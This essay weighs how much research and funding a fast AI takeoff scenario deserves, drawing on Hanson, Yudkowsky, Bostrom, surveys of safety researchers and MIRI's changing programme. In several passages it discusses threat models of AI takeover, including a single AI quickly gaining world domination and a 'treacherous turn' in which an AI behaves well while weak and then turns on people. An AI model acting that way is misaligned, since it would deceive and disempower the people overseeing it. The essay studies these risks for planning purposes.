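# Planning for a fast AI takeoff: how much work an unlikely scenario deserves

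## The fast-takeoff scenario and the objection to making it the default

In a fast AI takeoff, AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in almost all areas within days to months. Some researchers and funders who try to improve the long-term future plan for this as the scenario they expect, or at least as the one to prepare for first. The economist Robin Hanson objected to this in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a June 2022 essay on his blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson, a relative sceptic in the early discussion of AI risk, asked why anyone should expect AI to advance so differently from earlier technologies that people must work on controlling it long before it arrives.

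Hanson laments that such a large fraction of the people who take the long-term future seriously use one unlikely scenario as their default, meaning the future they assume when nobody has specified another. He does not mind if groups with small relative budgets explore scenarios "with proportionally small chances". A group's relative budget is its share of all resources spent on the same broad question, so on this view an institute with 2% of the money for long-term AI planning does nothing wrong by studying a future that has a 2% chance.

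A funder could accept either claim and reject the other, because they rest on different facts. Whether a small group may study fast takeoff depends on the size of the group, the size of the field and the chance of the scenario. To judge whether the complaint is fair, a funder would need to know what everyone else in the field assumes. Hanson gives no count, and he concedes that he has read only a small part of the later writing on AI risk. He also says he is puzzled that many AI risk experts seem to repudiate the extreme scenarios and still regard the work as urgent, but he doesn't offer an explanation. This seems to conflict with his complaint, because experts who repudiate fast takeoff are not treating it as their default, at least not openly. They may have other reasons for starting early, or their priorities may date from a time when they did believe in it.

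### The gradual scenario and the sudden one

Hanson bases the scenario he prefers on earlier broad technologies such as energy or transport. In this scenario, many competing suppliers sell AI systems of similar ability at similar prices. Abilities rise gradually, no faster than customers can put them to use. The systems are about as specialised as human workers are now, and they slowly displace people on particular tasks. Customers with money and flexibility adopt them first. People deal with most problems when they appear. In 2022 Hanson put AI's contribution to the economy at under 5%, and he thought nobody had more than a vague idea of what AI with a much larger share would look like.

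AI systems can still do harm in this world. Hanson expects them to hurt people mostly through the roles in which people already hurt each other, such as employers, suppliers or soldiers, and he expects competition to limit the damage as it does today. He imagines a taxi firm that uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would notice quickly and replace it. An AI that ran the whole firm, or an army, could do substantial damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But Hanson argues that owners and governments already know the danger of disobedient managers and generals and have methods that usually suffice, and that liability insurance can cover harm to bystanders. He would therefore save the money now and spend it once the systems exist in some detail. He had already made this case in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

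Hanson doubts the scenario that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended against him in a 2008 debate, which the two later published as a book. In this scenario, computers are familiar, weak and slowly improving until one team finds a few key insights. Its system then suddenly acquires general abilities strong enough to overwhelm every other power on Earth, and nobody controls it. Both men call this "foom". A plainer name is a local explosion, meaning a fast takeoff in which one small project outgrows the rest of the world combined.

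The safeguards in the taxi example would fail in a fast takeoff. The firm would have no equally strong rival system to switch to, and nobody could learn from a small accident before the large one. So much of the disagreement over whether to prepare early is about which of the two scenarios will happen.

Hanson doubts that AI progress will be so lumpy, by which he means that it comes in a few big jumps instead of many small steps. He grants that change within a narrow technology is often lumpy, but he argues that across a wider field the jumps in the many parts add up to smoother progress, and "mental tasks" is a wider field than energy or transport. An insight that put one system far ahead of all others across mental tasks in general would therefore be a bigger breakthrough than a big breakthrough in energy. He finds no such lumpiness in the history of tools, computers or machine learning,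 and he noted in 2022 that the leading machine-learning systems were fairly close together and improving gradually.

This argument from history is reasonable, but jumps in many small areas average out only if they are roughly independent of one another. If an advance in one area speeds up work in all the others, as it might once AI systems do AI research, the jumps can arrive together. People who take fast takeoff seriously have had that possibility in mind from the start.

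### Takeoff speeds and the origin of the idea

Takeoffs are usually classified by their speed. In a post for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure the time between the first AI of near-human level and AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas. They call a takeoff fast if this takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. Neither definition specifies how many projects take part. If ten firms stayed level with one another through a six-month takeoff, it would be fast but there would be no local explosion, so Hanson's case against a single runaway project does not automatically count against every fast takeoff.

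The idea of a fast takeoff goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated this as a question of returns, asking how much more intelligence a system gains when it applies the intelligence it has to improving itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then wrote a book about the prospect, *Superintelligence*. The Oxford Martin School (2014) summarised its argument as being that humanity's fate would come to depend on the machines, as the fate of many animal species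 now depends on people, but that people have the advantage of making the first move.

Yudkowsky illustrates the question about returns with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, but he doesn't base an argument on the similarity. The reaction depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. It dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. In Chicago *k* was 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, and the physicists shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. It grew so slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of fission products. Without the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*.

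For AI, Yudkowsky sketches three cases:

- With *k* below 1, each round of self-improvement yields less than the last and progress fizzles.
- With *k* slightly above 1, AI adds to economic growth bit by bit, and no single system contributes more than a tiny fraction of the world's progress in computer science. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed it.
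- With *k* well above 1 and quick reinvestment, the first system to sustain such returns improves itself at great speed, for instance by rewriting its own software or obtaining far more computing power, with no need to wait for new chip factories.

The speed of takeoff thus depends on both the size of the return and the delay before a system can reinvest it. The middle case could still be fast. Yudkowsky cites an earlier paper in which Hanson predicted a world economy that doubles in a month to a year. The two men seem to disagree less about whether the world could change very fast than about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else.

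Bostrom modeled the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort that goes into improving it (optimization power) divided by the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance). He expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because success attracts money and then because the system would do most of the work of improving itself, beginning at a point he calls the crossover. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though he could not exclude a slow one. He defines fast as minutes to days and moderate as months or years, so a six-month takeoff, which is fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, is moderate by his.

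*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, uses Google to illustrate a doubt about the crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, the improvement saves Google 0.05% of its labour, and its next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast. To reach the crossover, a project would have to supply most of what it needs for its own progress. More money and attention may speed a project up a good deal and still leave it far from that point. A crossover remains possible, but anyone who believes in a fast takeoff has to explain how a project would reach it.

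### Why the chance of a scenario does not settle its priority

Agreeing on the probability of a fast takeoff would not settle the dispute, because how much work to fund doesn't depend on probability alone. A few ideas from economics and ethics show why.

Many of the people Hanson has in mind are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Suppose 100 more generations of eight billion people, 800 billion in all, could live if civilisation survives. An action that raises the chance of survival by one in 100,000 then saves, on average, eight million of those lives. This explains why a longtermist may care about an unlikely disaster, but it gives no reason to prefer work on fast takeoff to work on slow takeoff, since the same future is at stake in both if both can end badly.

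Comparing the two requires expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. If fast takeoff has a 5% chance and slow takeoff 95% (illustrative figures, not estimates), a project that improves the outcome by 100 units only in a fast takeoff has an expected value of 5. A project that improves the outcome by 4 units only in a slow takeoff has an expected value of 3.8. The fast-takeoff project has the higher expected value because of its leverage, which is how much a given effort improves the outcome if the scenario happens. Slow takeoff is 19 times as likely in this example, so work aimed at fast takeoff needs 19 times the leverage to have the same expected value.

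Leverage in turn depends on how much work other people do. Research usually has diminishing returns, because researchers tend to solve the easy and valuable problems first. In a post on research priorities, Cotton-Barratt argues that the benefits of work in a field with many different problems grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent, so going from 10 researchers to 20 brings about as much benefit as going from 100 to 200. A funder should look at marginal value, the value added by the next unit of effort given what others have done and will do. The average value of the field's past work can mislead, since a result that nobody produces now will often come later anyway. In Cotton-Barratt's example of medical research, if funding grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months per decade, an extra 3% of resources adds about 0.6 months of healthy life.

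The logarithmic rule is an approximation, and Cotton-Barratt expects higher returns than it predicts at the very start of a field, which would include work on a little-studied scenario. As a rough guide, though, the rule makes sense of both of Hanson's claims. Suppose there are 100 researchers, a 5% chance of fast takeoff, and equal benefits from a given proportional increase in work on either scenario. If only two of the 100 study fast takeoff, the next recruit does about twice as much good by joining them as by joining the other 98. If 50 study fast takeoff, the next recruit does only one-nineteenth as much good by joining them as by joining the other 50. A funder therefore can't tell from a scenario's low probability alone whether it is badly neglected or badly overcrowded.

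The value of safety work done today also depends on how much will be done later. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect that in a slow takeoff researchers would come to know what kind of system they face, and that public concern could produce perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. If the figure is 200 times, a 1% increase in today's work would raise the eventual total by only about 0.005% in a slow takeoff. In a fast takeoff, with no time for later work, it would raise the total by the full 1%. Under the logarithmic rule, today's work would therefore have about 200 times as much leverage in a fast takeoff, enough to outweigh odds of 19 to 1 against it roughly tenfold. For this reason Cotton-Barratt and Ord approved of the AI safety community's focus on fast takeoff, and their argument does not require fast takeoff to be more likely than slow takeoff.

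The calculation assumes that work done beforehand helps in a fast takeoff. One concern is that safety research today is near-sighted, because nobody knows what form AI will take, and a fast takeoff would leave little time to redo work that had missed its target. If such a takeoff would go equally badly whatever people had done, the work has zero leverage and isn't worthwhile, however likely the takeoff is.

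Hanson expects suppliers, customers and courts to handle problems as they appear in the gradual scenario. If he is right, early work on that scenario adds little, and most of the early money spent on AI risk should go to the sudden scenario. He can avoid this conclusion by arguing that the money would do more good saved or spent on something else. But that is a claim about the value of early work, and the low probability of a fast takeoff does not establish it.

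A funder can first ask why a group plans for fast takeoff, because a group that thinks it likely needs different evidence from one that is hedging against it. The funder can then estimate how likely the scenario is, under a stated definition, and how far work done now would improve the outcome in a fast takeoff and in a slow one. Those estimates help the funder judge how the whole field should divide its effort. Whether one small group should work on the unlikely scenario depends on what everyone else is doing, so that question comes next. Finally, the funder can decide which signs would reveal a mistaken default, whether some work is useful in several scenarios, and what evidence should change the division of effort.

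## Finding out why a group plans for fast takeoff

Suppose three research groups each spend their whole budget on fast takeoff. The first believes it is the most likely future. The second thinks it is unlikely but expects its own work to matter most if a fast takeoff happens. The third group's founders planned around a fast takeoff years ago, and nobody has raised the matter since. Hanson's complaint about treating an unlikely scenario as the default applies to all three, but good evidence that fast takeoff is improbable should affect them very differently.

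A group's default scenario can be a forecast, a planning assumption or a habit. A forecast is the future the group considers most likely, and evidence about probability can overturn it. A planning assumption is a future the group prepares for because it thinks work matters most there. It can be justified even if that future is unlikely, as long as the work would make enough difference. A habit is an assumption nobody chose. It may happen to be right, but nobody in the group knows what would make it wrong. People in the same group can also hold the default for different reasons. For example, the director may be hedging against a 5% risk while staff who joined later take the scenario for granted.

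### Questions that separate a forecast, a planning assumption and a habit

A funder could ask a group the following:

- What probability do you give to fast takeoff, and how do you define it?
- What would you do differently if the probability were 5%?
- At what probability would you stop working on it?
- Which of your projects would be useless in a slow takeoff?
- When did you last change your estimate, and what did you change in your programme as a result?

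If a group answers 60% to the opening question, its forecast makes work aimed at fast takeoff worth choosing even if that work has only about two-thirds of the leverage of work aimed at slow takeoff. At 5%, it would need 19 times the leverage. So if the group says it would carry on unchanged at 5%, it must also believe the work has very high leverage, and the funder should ask for its argument for that as well.

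A group that plans for fast takeoff should be able to say how improbable the scenario would have to be for it to stop. If the group believes its work has 200 times as much leverage in a fast takeoff, then planning for fast takeoff and planning for slower takeoff break even when the probability of fast takeoff is about 0.5%. The exact threshold matters less than whether the group has one. A group that would keep planning for fast takeoff at any probability either assumes the scenario always deserves attention or hasn't thought about when it would stop.

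Habit is harder to detect, because people can usually think of a reason when asked. The leverage argument is public and easy to repeat, and a group may offer it sincerely without having used it to choose a project. Old grant applications and hiring plans are better evidence than an answer given on the spot. The question about useless projects also helps, because if no project depends on the speed of takeoff, the group's default does little harm, whatever its origin.

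### The reasons people give

The simplest reason to plan for fast takeoff is that it is likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes how AI systems that automate much of AI research could compress years of progress into months or weeks. This could happen inside AI laboratories before the systems had much effect on the economy. The gradual adoption that Hanson expects people to learn from would then come too late to warn anyone. *The Problem*, an explainer of the case for AI risk, adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that computers can have far more working memory than a brain. An AI that could do everything the cleverest people can do would therefore probably be much faster than them and have much more memory from the start.

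The hardware argument is a good reason to expect a large gap once an AI has the full range of human abilities. It is a weaker reason to expect that gap to open suddenly, since AI systems could overtake people at one task after another for many years before they covered the full range. The review also describes researchers who think lasting bottlenecks will limit the pace no matter how much of the research AI does. Still, someone convinced by the arguments for speed is making a forecast, and the right way to challenge it is with evidence about how likely fast takeoff is.

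A group may also plan for fast takeoff because it expects its work to make more difference there. Cotton-Barratt and Ord based their case on how little time a fast takeoff would leave for later work. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris considers who would do that work. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious beforehand than it does now, so people who already worry about it will do most of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems have many of the same faults first, and companies do a lot of work to fix them. An early researcher then contributes only what the companies would have missed. This argument supports fast takeoff as a planning assumption even for someone who gives it a 5% chance.

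A related reason is that people might have no chance to correct their mistakes. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) traces this to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom assumed that AI would improve in a discontinuous jump. He needed this assumption to argue that developers could not solve alignment by trial and error, and that an AI could make a "treacherous turn", behaving well while it is weak and turning on people once it is strong. If progress were gradual, people would presumably see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a similar argument in an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026). He said that today's AI systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, and that once they could succeed, nobody would get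 a second chance to learn from the error.

Other versions of the argument do not depend on a single fatal moment. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an explosion would probably speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to understand and respond. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, has a similar worry. In an interview, he doubted that current methods of risk assessment and governance are mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong in a rapid intelligence explosion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz covers the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

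These arguments concern when people must do the work, so they too support a planning assumption. They favour planning for fast takeoff only to the extent that people could correct their mistakes in a slow one, and some readers of Adamczewski's essay doubted that they could. One imagined years or decades of worsening accidents, with bitter political disagreement after each, until one was fatal. Another thought people might see an early misalignment, find it hard to fix, and keep using the system because it was useful enough. If these readers are right, early work on slow takeoff has more leverage than Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument suggests.

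People also point to severity. A single AI that outgrew everyone else could take complete control of the future, and in Adamczewski's view the harms in most arguments that don't assume a jump are rarely existential, meaning they would rarely end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. This matters a great deal to a longtermist, but it doesn't settle which scenario to prioritize. Suppose half of fast takeoffs end in an existential catastrophe and only a twentieth of slow ones do. With a 5% chance of fast takeoff, the fast scenario contributes 2.5 percentage points of risk and the slow one 4.75. Fast takeoff is ten times as dangerous in this example but accounts for only about a third of the total risk. Severity can support planning for fast takeoff, but only if the difference is very large or there is also some reason to think the work would help more.

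Some philosophers also deny that gradual change is much safer. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts the usual picture of an abrupt AI takeover with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions build on each other until society crosses a critical threshold. On this view, the slow scenario can be just as severe.

Finally, a single AI is easier to reason about. A researcher who assumes that one system will be far stronger than everything else can study that system and its goals and leave out rival firms, regulators and customers. Shlegeris says that technical research for a fast takeoff basically consists of answering technical questions, while in a slow takeoff the choice of project depends on predictions about what will be obvious to whom, and when. The best defence of starting with the simple case is that some results may carry over to the complicated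 one. This makes fast takeoff a reasonable model to think with and, in a limited sense, a planning assumption, but it isn't evidence that the scenario will happen. This reason also seems the most likely to turn into a habit, because people can forget that they chose the model for convenience and keep using it.

Adamczewski thought it was often unclear which argument actually motivated people, and he described some possible attitudes. Some longtermists think a sudden jump is probable and would reconsider if it weren't. Some prioritise AI for reasons unrelated to a jump. Others work on the possibility of a jump however unlikely it is, because they see no other plausible way to affect the long-term future. A reader suggested that some people think a jump is likely enough to deserve serious attention, though perhaps well below 50%, and that they should move to something else if it came to look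 much less likely. The reader had the impression that many people think this way but did not claim to know how many. Hanson's objection is unfair to those people if they have worked out that the effort is worthwhile at those odds, since they never claimed that fast takeoff was the likely future.

### MIRI as a group that acted on belief

MIRI is the clearest example of an organisation that built its programme on a forecast. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. According to MIRI's own history, its original goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities of people interested in existential risk and in better reasoning. In 2013 it began working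 on "agent foundations", theoretical research on how intelligent agents reason and choose, and from 2017 to 2020 it put most of its effort into a new programme with much more engineering. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, and in 2023 made policy and public communication its priorities.

A forecast of fast takeoff was only one of the beliefs behind MIRI's programme. Yudkowsky had defended the idea of a local intelligence explosion against Hanson in 2008, and it remained important to his later arguments. *Continuity Assumptions*, a post that favours the gradual view, lists 13 numbered points in his 2022 case for doom in which discontinuity is either the whole point or a significant part of the difficulty. But MIRI also has views on when AI will arrive and how badly it will go. In an autumn 2023 poll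 answered by most of its researchers, the median estimate was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, was nine years away. MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspend frontier AI research. Someone could hold both views without expecting takeoff to last only months, so persuading MIRI that takeoff would be slow might change less of its programme than a critic hoped.

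MIRI seems to change course when its beliefs change. It turned to alignment after Yudkowsky rejected his earlier view about intelligence and morality. Before it changed course again in 2023, it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the public and policymakers had been more receptive than MIRI expected. Asking MIRI to justify its leverage would miss the main disagreement, because its staff do not think they are hedging against a 5% risk.

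MIRI's budget was small at first. Its summer fundraiser in 2015 brought in $631,957 from 263 donors, and Soares (2015) called it the biggest the institute had ever run. A later drive raised $589,248 from 251 donors, $160,000 short of its target. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) reported that its yearly spending between 2019 and 2024 ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million. Spending was highest in 2020, when the team was at its largest, and lowest in 2022, after MIRI had scaled back.

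MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025* gives a more detailed picture of the change of direction:

| Spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.25 million | $1.76 million |
| Outreach | $1.76 million | $3.80 million |
| Management and fundraising | $1.47 million | $2.09 million |
| Total | $6.48 million | $7.66 million |

Research fell from half of MIRI's spending to less than a quarter. The share spent on technical alignment may be even smaller, because MIRI counts most of its governance work as research in its 2026 budget and describes its remaining in-house alignment research as small. The median projection for that budget was $8 million in total.

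A forecast does not determine what a group should do about it. MIRI has pursued several quite different programmes while remaining concerned about smarter-than-human AI, and it most recently changed course because it had become less hopeful about technical research and more hopeful about politics. A donor who gave money in 2018 for technical work would now be paying mostly for something else. MIRI admitted in 2025 that it did not know how many of its past funders would support the new work.

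### How Shlegeris found a fast takeoff in his own assumptions

By 2022 Shlegeris was mostly persuaded that takeoff would be slow, but his picture of how AGI would arrive still implicitly assumed a fast one. He noticed this because he kept misunderstanding colleagues who expected a slow takeoff. He had thought they disagreed with him about particular research ideas, but they actually had a different idea of what their job was.

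Shlegeris's example is a set of proposals for aligning systems like those that already existed. In one of them, "debate", AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. In another, iterated distillation and amplification, people use AI systems to help them train and supervise more capable ones. Shlegeris had treated such proposals as ideas that nobody would have without a special interest in alignment, which is a natural view if AGI arrives suddenly in a world that has paid the problem little attention. In a slow takeoff, though, developers will have used AI systems for years to answer questions, and using them to check a new system will seem obvious. Shlegeris came to think that people would adopt simple versions of these methods anyway, and that the useful work was to find out how far the methods could go and where they would fail.

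This changes which projects are worth funding. In a fast takeoff, early researchers try to solve the technical problem themselves, as in any normal field. In a slow takeoff, they are in what Shlegeris calls a "weird collaboration across time" with a much larger number of later researchers, who will have better systems to study but may be too careless or plan too little. Early researchers should therefore look for problems the later ones will neglect, since doing work early that would have been done anyway adds little.

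To expose Shlegeris's habit, a funder would have had to ask why a particular project was needed and who else would do it. Asking him for a probability would not have been enough, because he would have said, truthfully, that he thought slow takeoff more likely. This is only one person's account. A commenter on the post claimed that safety researchers often do worse work because they don't think enough about takeoff speeds, but did not say how many do.

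### Whether fast takeoff was ever the field's default

The early published arguments relied on a sudden jump. Adamczewski found that *Superintelligence* made a single case combining the alignment problem, a discontinuous jump and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe was likely. By 2019, Christiano and Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, had dropped the assumption of a jump and argued that misaligned AI could gradually reduce the influence of human values as it spread through the economy. Other people worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski observed that these newer arguments were generally less detailed. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) lists at least six serious arguments and notes that a person could believe any one of them without the others.

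Fast takeoff was never the majority forecast among AI researchers in general. In a survey from the early 2010s, which Vincent Müller and Bostrom describe in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, respondents estimated the chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of human-level AI existing. The median answer was 10% overall and 5% among the most-cited researchers. A takeoff lasting days to months would fall within those two years, so a consistent respondent could not have given it a higher probability than their two-year estimate. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a later survey in which the median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

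But Hanson was complaining about people who work on the long-term future, not AI researchers in general. The best evidence about the people he meant comes from *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, mostly at organisations such as MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category.

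In one scenario, labelled "Superintelligence", a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of complete world domination, which is close to a local explosion. The other four were a takeover by several influence-seeking AIs, a gradual loss of influence to AIs that pursue easily measured goals, a war that AI makes worse, and deliberate misuse. The median probability for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, so about three-quarters of respondents gave it no more than a fifth of the danger. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents' confidence in their answers was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

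These figures assume that an AI catastrophe happens, so they don't estimate the chance of fast takeoff. A respondent who thought an AI catastrophe 20% likely, and gave "Superintelligence" a tenth of that, would put the chance of a "Superintelligence" catastrophe at 2%. The same person might think fast takeoff much more likely, because a fast takeoff can end well or involve several AIs. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett advised caution about their results. They said they would do many things differently another time, and some readers had found it unclear which catastrophes to count.

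Even so, the survey suggests that in 2020 most of the field didn't expect a local explosion. The field may once have leaned that way, because 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since they began this work. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warn that some of them may have come to think that another catastrophe would happen first. Hanson's complaint is more plausible as a claim about attention. The "Superintelligence" scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents thought it about equally likely. That could reflect a sensible planning assumption or habit, and the survey didn't include a question about which scenario people's own projects assumed.

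Opinion on the speed of takeoff was still divided in early 2026. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an open dispute among people who expect years of gradual improvement, a rapid feedback loop, or bottlenecks. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that researchers disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion is possible and how risky it would be. The study selected participants partly for the diversity of their views, so it is better evidence of what the disagreements are than of how many people hold each view.

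By November 2026 some prominent forecasters had moved sharply towards a fast scenario. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasters all expected an AI that could take over AI research to arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. These forecasts are about arrival dates, but together they imply a substantial chance that AI would go from automating AI research to automating all white-collar work in less than a year. AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas would be a further step.

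Christiano had changed his view too. His earlier argument for worrying about AI did not need a sudden jump, but in the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he expected much faster gains within a year or two as AI began to automate AI research. He saw a high risk that AI systems would take control from people within three years, though he placed much of that risk after the coming year. A group that planned for fast takeoff in 2020 out of habit could now cite Christiano for support, even though his reasons had nothing to do with its original choice.

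Mowshowitz thought most of these changes went in the right direction, but he worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as their baseline when it was only a possibility. He considered a plan bad if it needed more time than that or had no fallback in case things took longer. A funder who hears a confident forecast of fast takeoff in late 2026 should therefore ask when the group adopted that forecast and whether it had already chosen its projects.

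## Defining the scenario and estimating its probability

A probability for fast takeoff is of little use until its author says what would count as one. Of two people who both give it a 30% chance, one may expect the world economy to double within a year, with dozens of firms sharing the growth, while the other may expect a single laboratory's system to overpower everyone else in a week.

### What each version requires

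In 2017 Hanson described a local explosion. It begins with one AI system and its supporting team, both tiny on a global scale. Either the team finds a big innovation in how the system is built, or the system grows past a natural threshold beyond which size brings unusual returns. The improved system then helps the team find several more innovations, while other teams and their systems improve much less. Within hours to months, the team and its system are better than the rest of the world combined at some key task, such as stealing resources or improving the system's own abilities, and in effect they take over.

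Hanson stressed that a believer in this scenario has to accept that machines will soon become far smarter than people, that a world full of them would innovate much faster than ours, and that one small team will outgrow everyone else, including the teams with similar systems. The first two claims could be true even if every project that started small stayed small relative to the whole.

The requirement that the project starts small matters more than it did in 2017, because the leading AI companies are no longer small. A company that already owns a large share of the world's AI computing power needs a much smaller jump to outgrow its rivals than the small team Hanson imagined. If such a company outgrew everyone else over a few months, that might be just as dangerous, but it would not be a local explosion in Hanson's sense. A group that worries about this scenario should give it a separate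 probability.

Christiano's definition concerns the economy, not projects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expects a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year and a one-year doubling means growth of 100%, both far outside modern experience.

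Anyone could check this test against economic statistics, without having to decide when AI has reached human level. But the statistics measure AI's effect on the economy, so they could miss a takeoff inside a laboratory. One participant in a forum discussion of the test pointed out that a slow takeoff requires AI well short of superhuman to be able to double the economy in four years, businesses to want to use it for that, regulators to let them, and nobody to build something far stronger in the meantime. So someone who doubts that moderately capable AI will do much for the economy, but still expects very powerful AI eventually, has reason to give fast takeoff a higher probability by Christiano's test.

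In that discussion in late 2021, Christiano gave about a 30% chance to fast takeoff by his own test, and perhaps 10–20% to the more extreme kind of world Yudkowsky imagines. The 30% is surprisingly high for someone defending the gradual view, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also reports that he gave fast takeoff about one chance in three. Another participant put fast takeoff at 70% in the ordinary sense and at about 85% by Christiano's test, a difference due entirely to the definition.

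Christiano's estimate also depended on when AI arrives. If powerful AI came within ten years, he expected a much quicker takeoff, with a median length of perhaps a year and very likely at least two months. He did not think the arguments for such an early arrival were strong enough to give it a 20% chance, so his 30% mostly reflects scenarios in which powerful AI arrives after 2031. By his reasoning, someone who expects it sooner should use a higher figure.

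### What earlier technologies suggest

Hanson was much more confident than Christiano that the extreme version would not happen. In the 2008 exchange of posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he gave less than a 1% chance that a single designed AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 10%.

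To test the idea, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that owns a set of tools for making tools. Each tool helps improve the others, and the company keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter most of the world's industries at once. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who saw in 1962 that computers could help people make better computer tools. Engelbart's team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it gave the first public demonstration of the mouse. But the team didn't take over any industries. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

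Hanson doubted that a few missing insights explained the failure. He thought that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as the big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of people who make and use the tools. A small team working in secret has to find them all itself. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not feed back strongly enough into the work of improving them. The mouse made programmers somewhat more productive, but it did not improve the brains of the people who designed the next tool.

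Engelbart is only one example, and Hanson chose it. Hanson's list of factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead is more useful to a funder. The gap tends to be wide if success depends on a few crucial design choices or if each win makes the next one easier, and narrow if competitors can learn what the others are doing, share standards or depend on one another's products. Hanson thought information had become much harder to contain over the course of history, and that this was why farming and industry left more survivors than the first form of life did. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added another factor, which was how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. Most of these factors can be observed in AI companies today. For instance, if laboratories stopped publishing and their staff stopped moving between them, a local explosion would become somewhat more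 likely.

Hanson's other argument from history is about the whole economy, which he sees as growing steadily for long periods, interrupted by rare changes to a much faster rate. The changes he counts came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. In 2008 he wrote that if the pattern continues, another change is due within roughly a century. The change would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to every month. By 2023 he estimated that the change would take roughly a decade.

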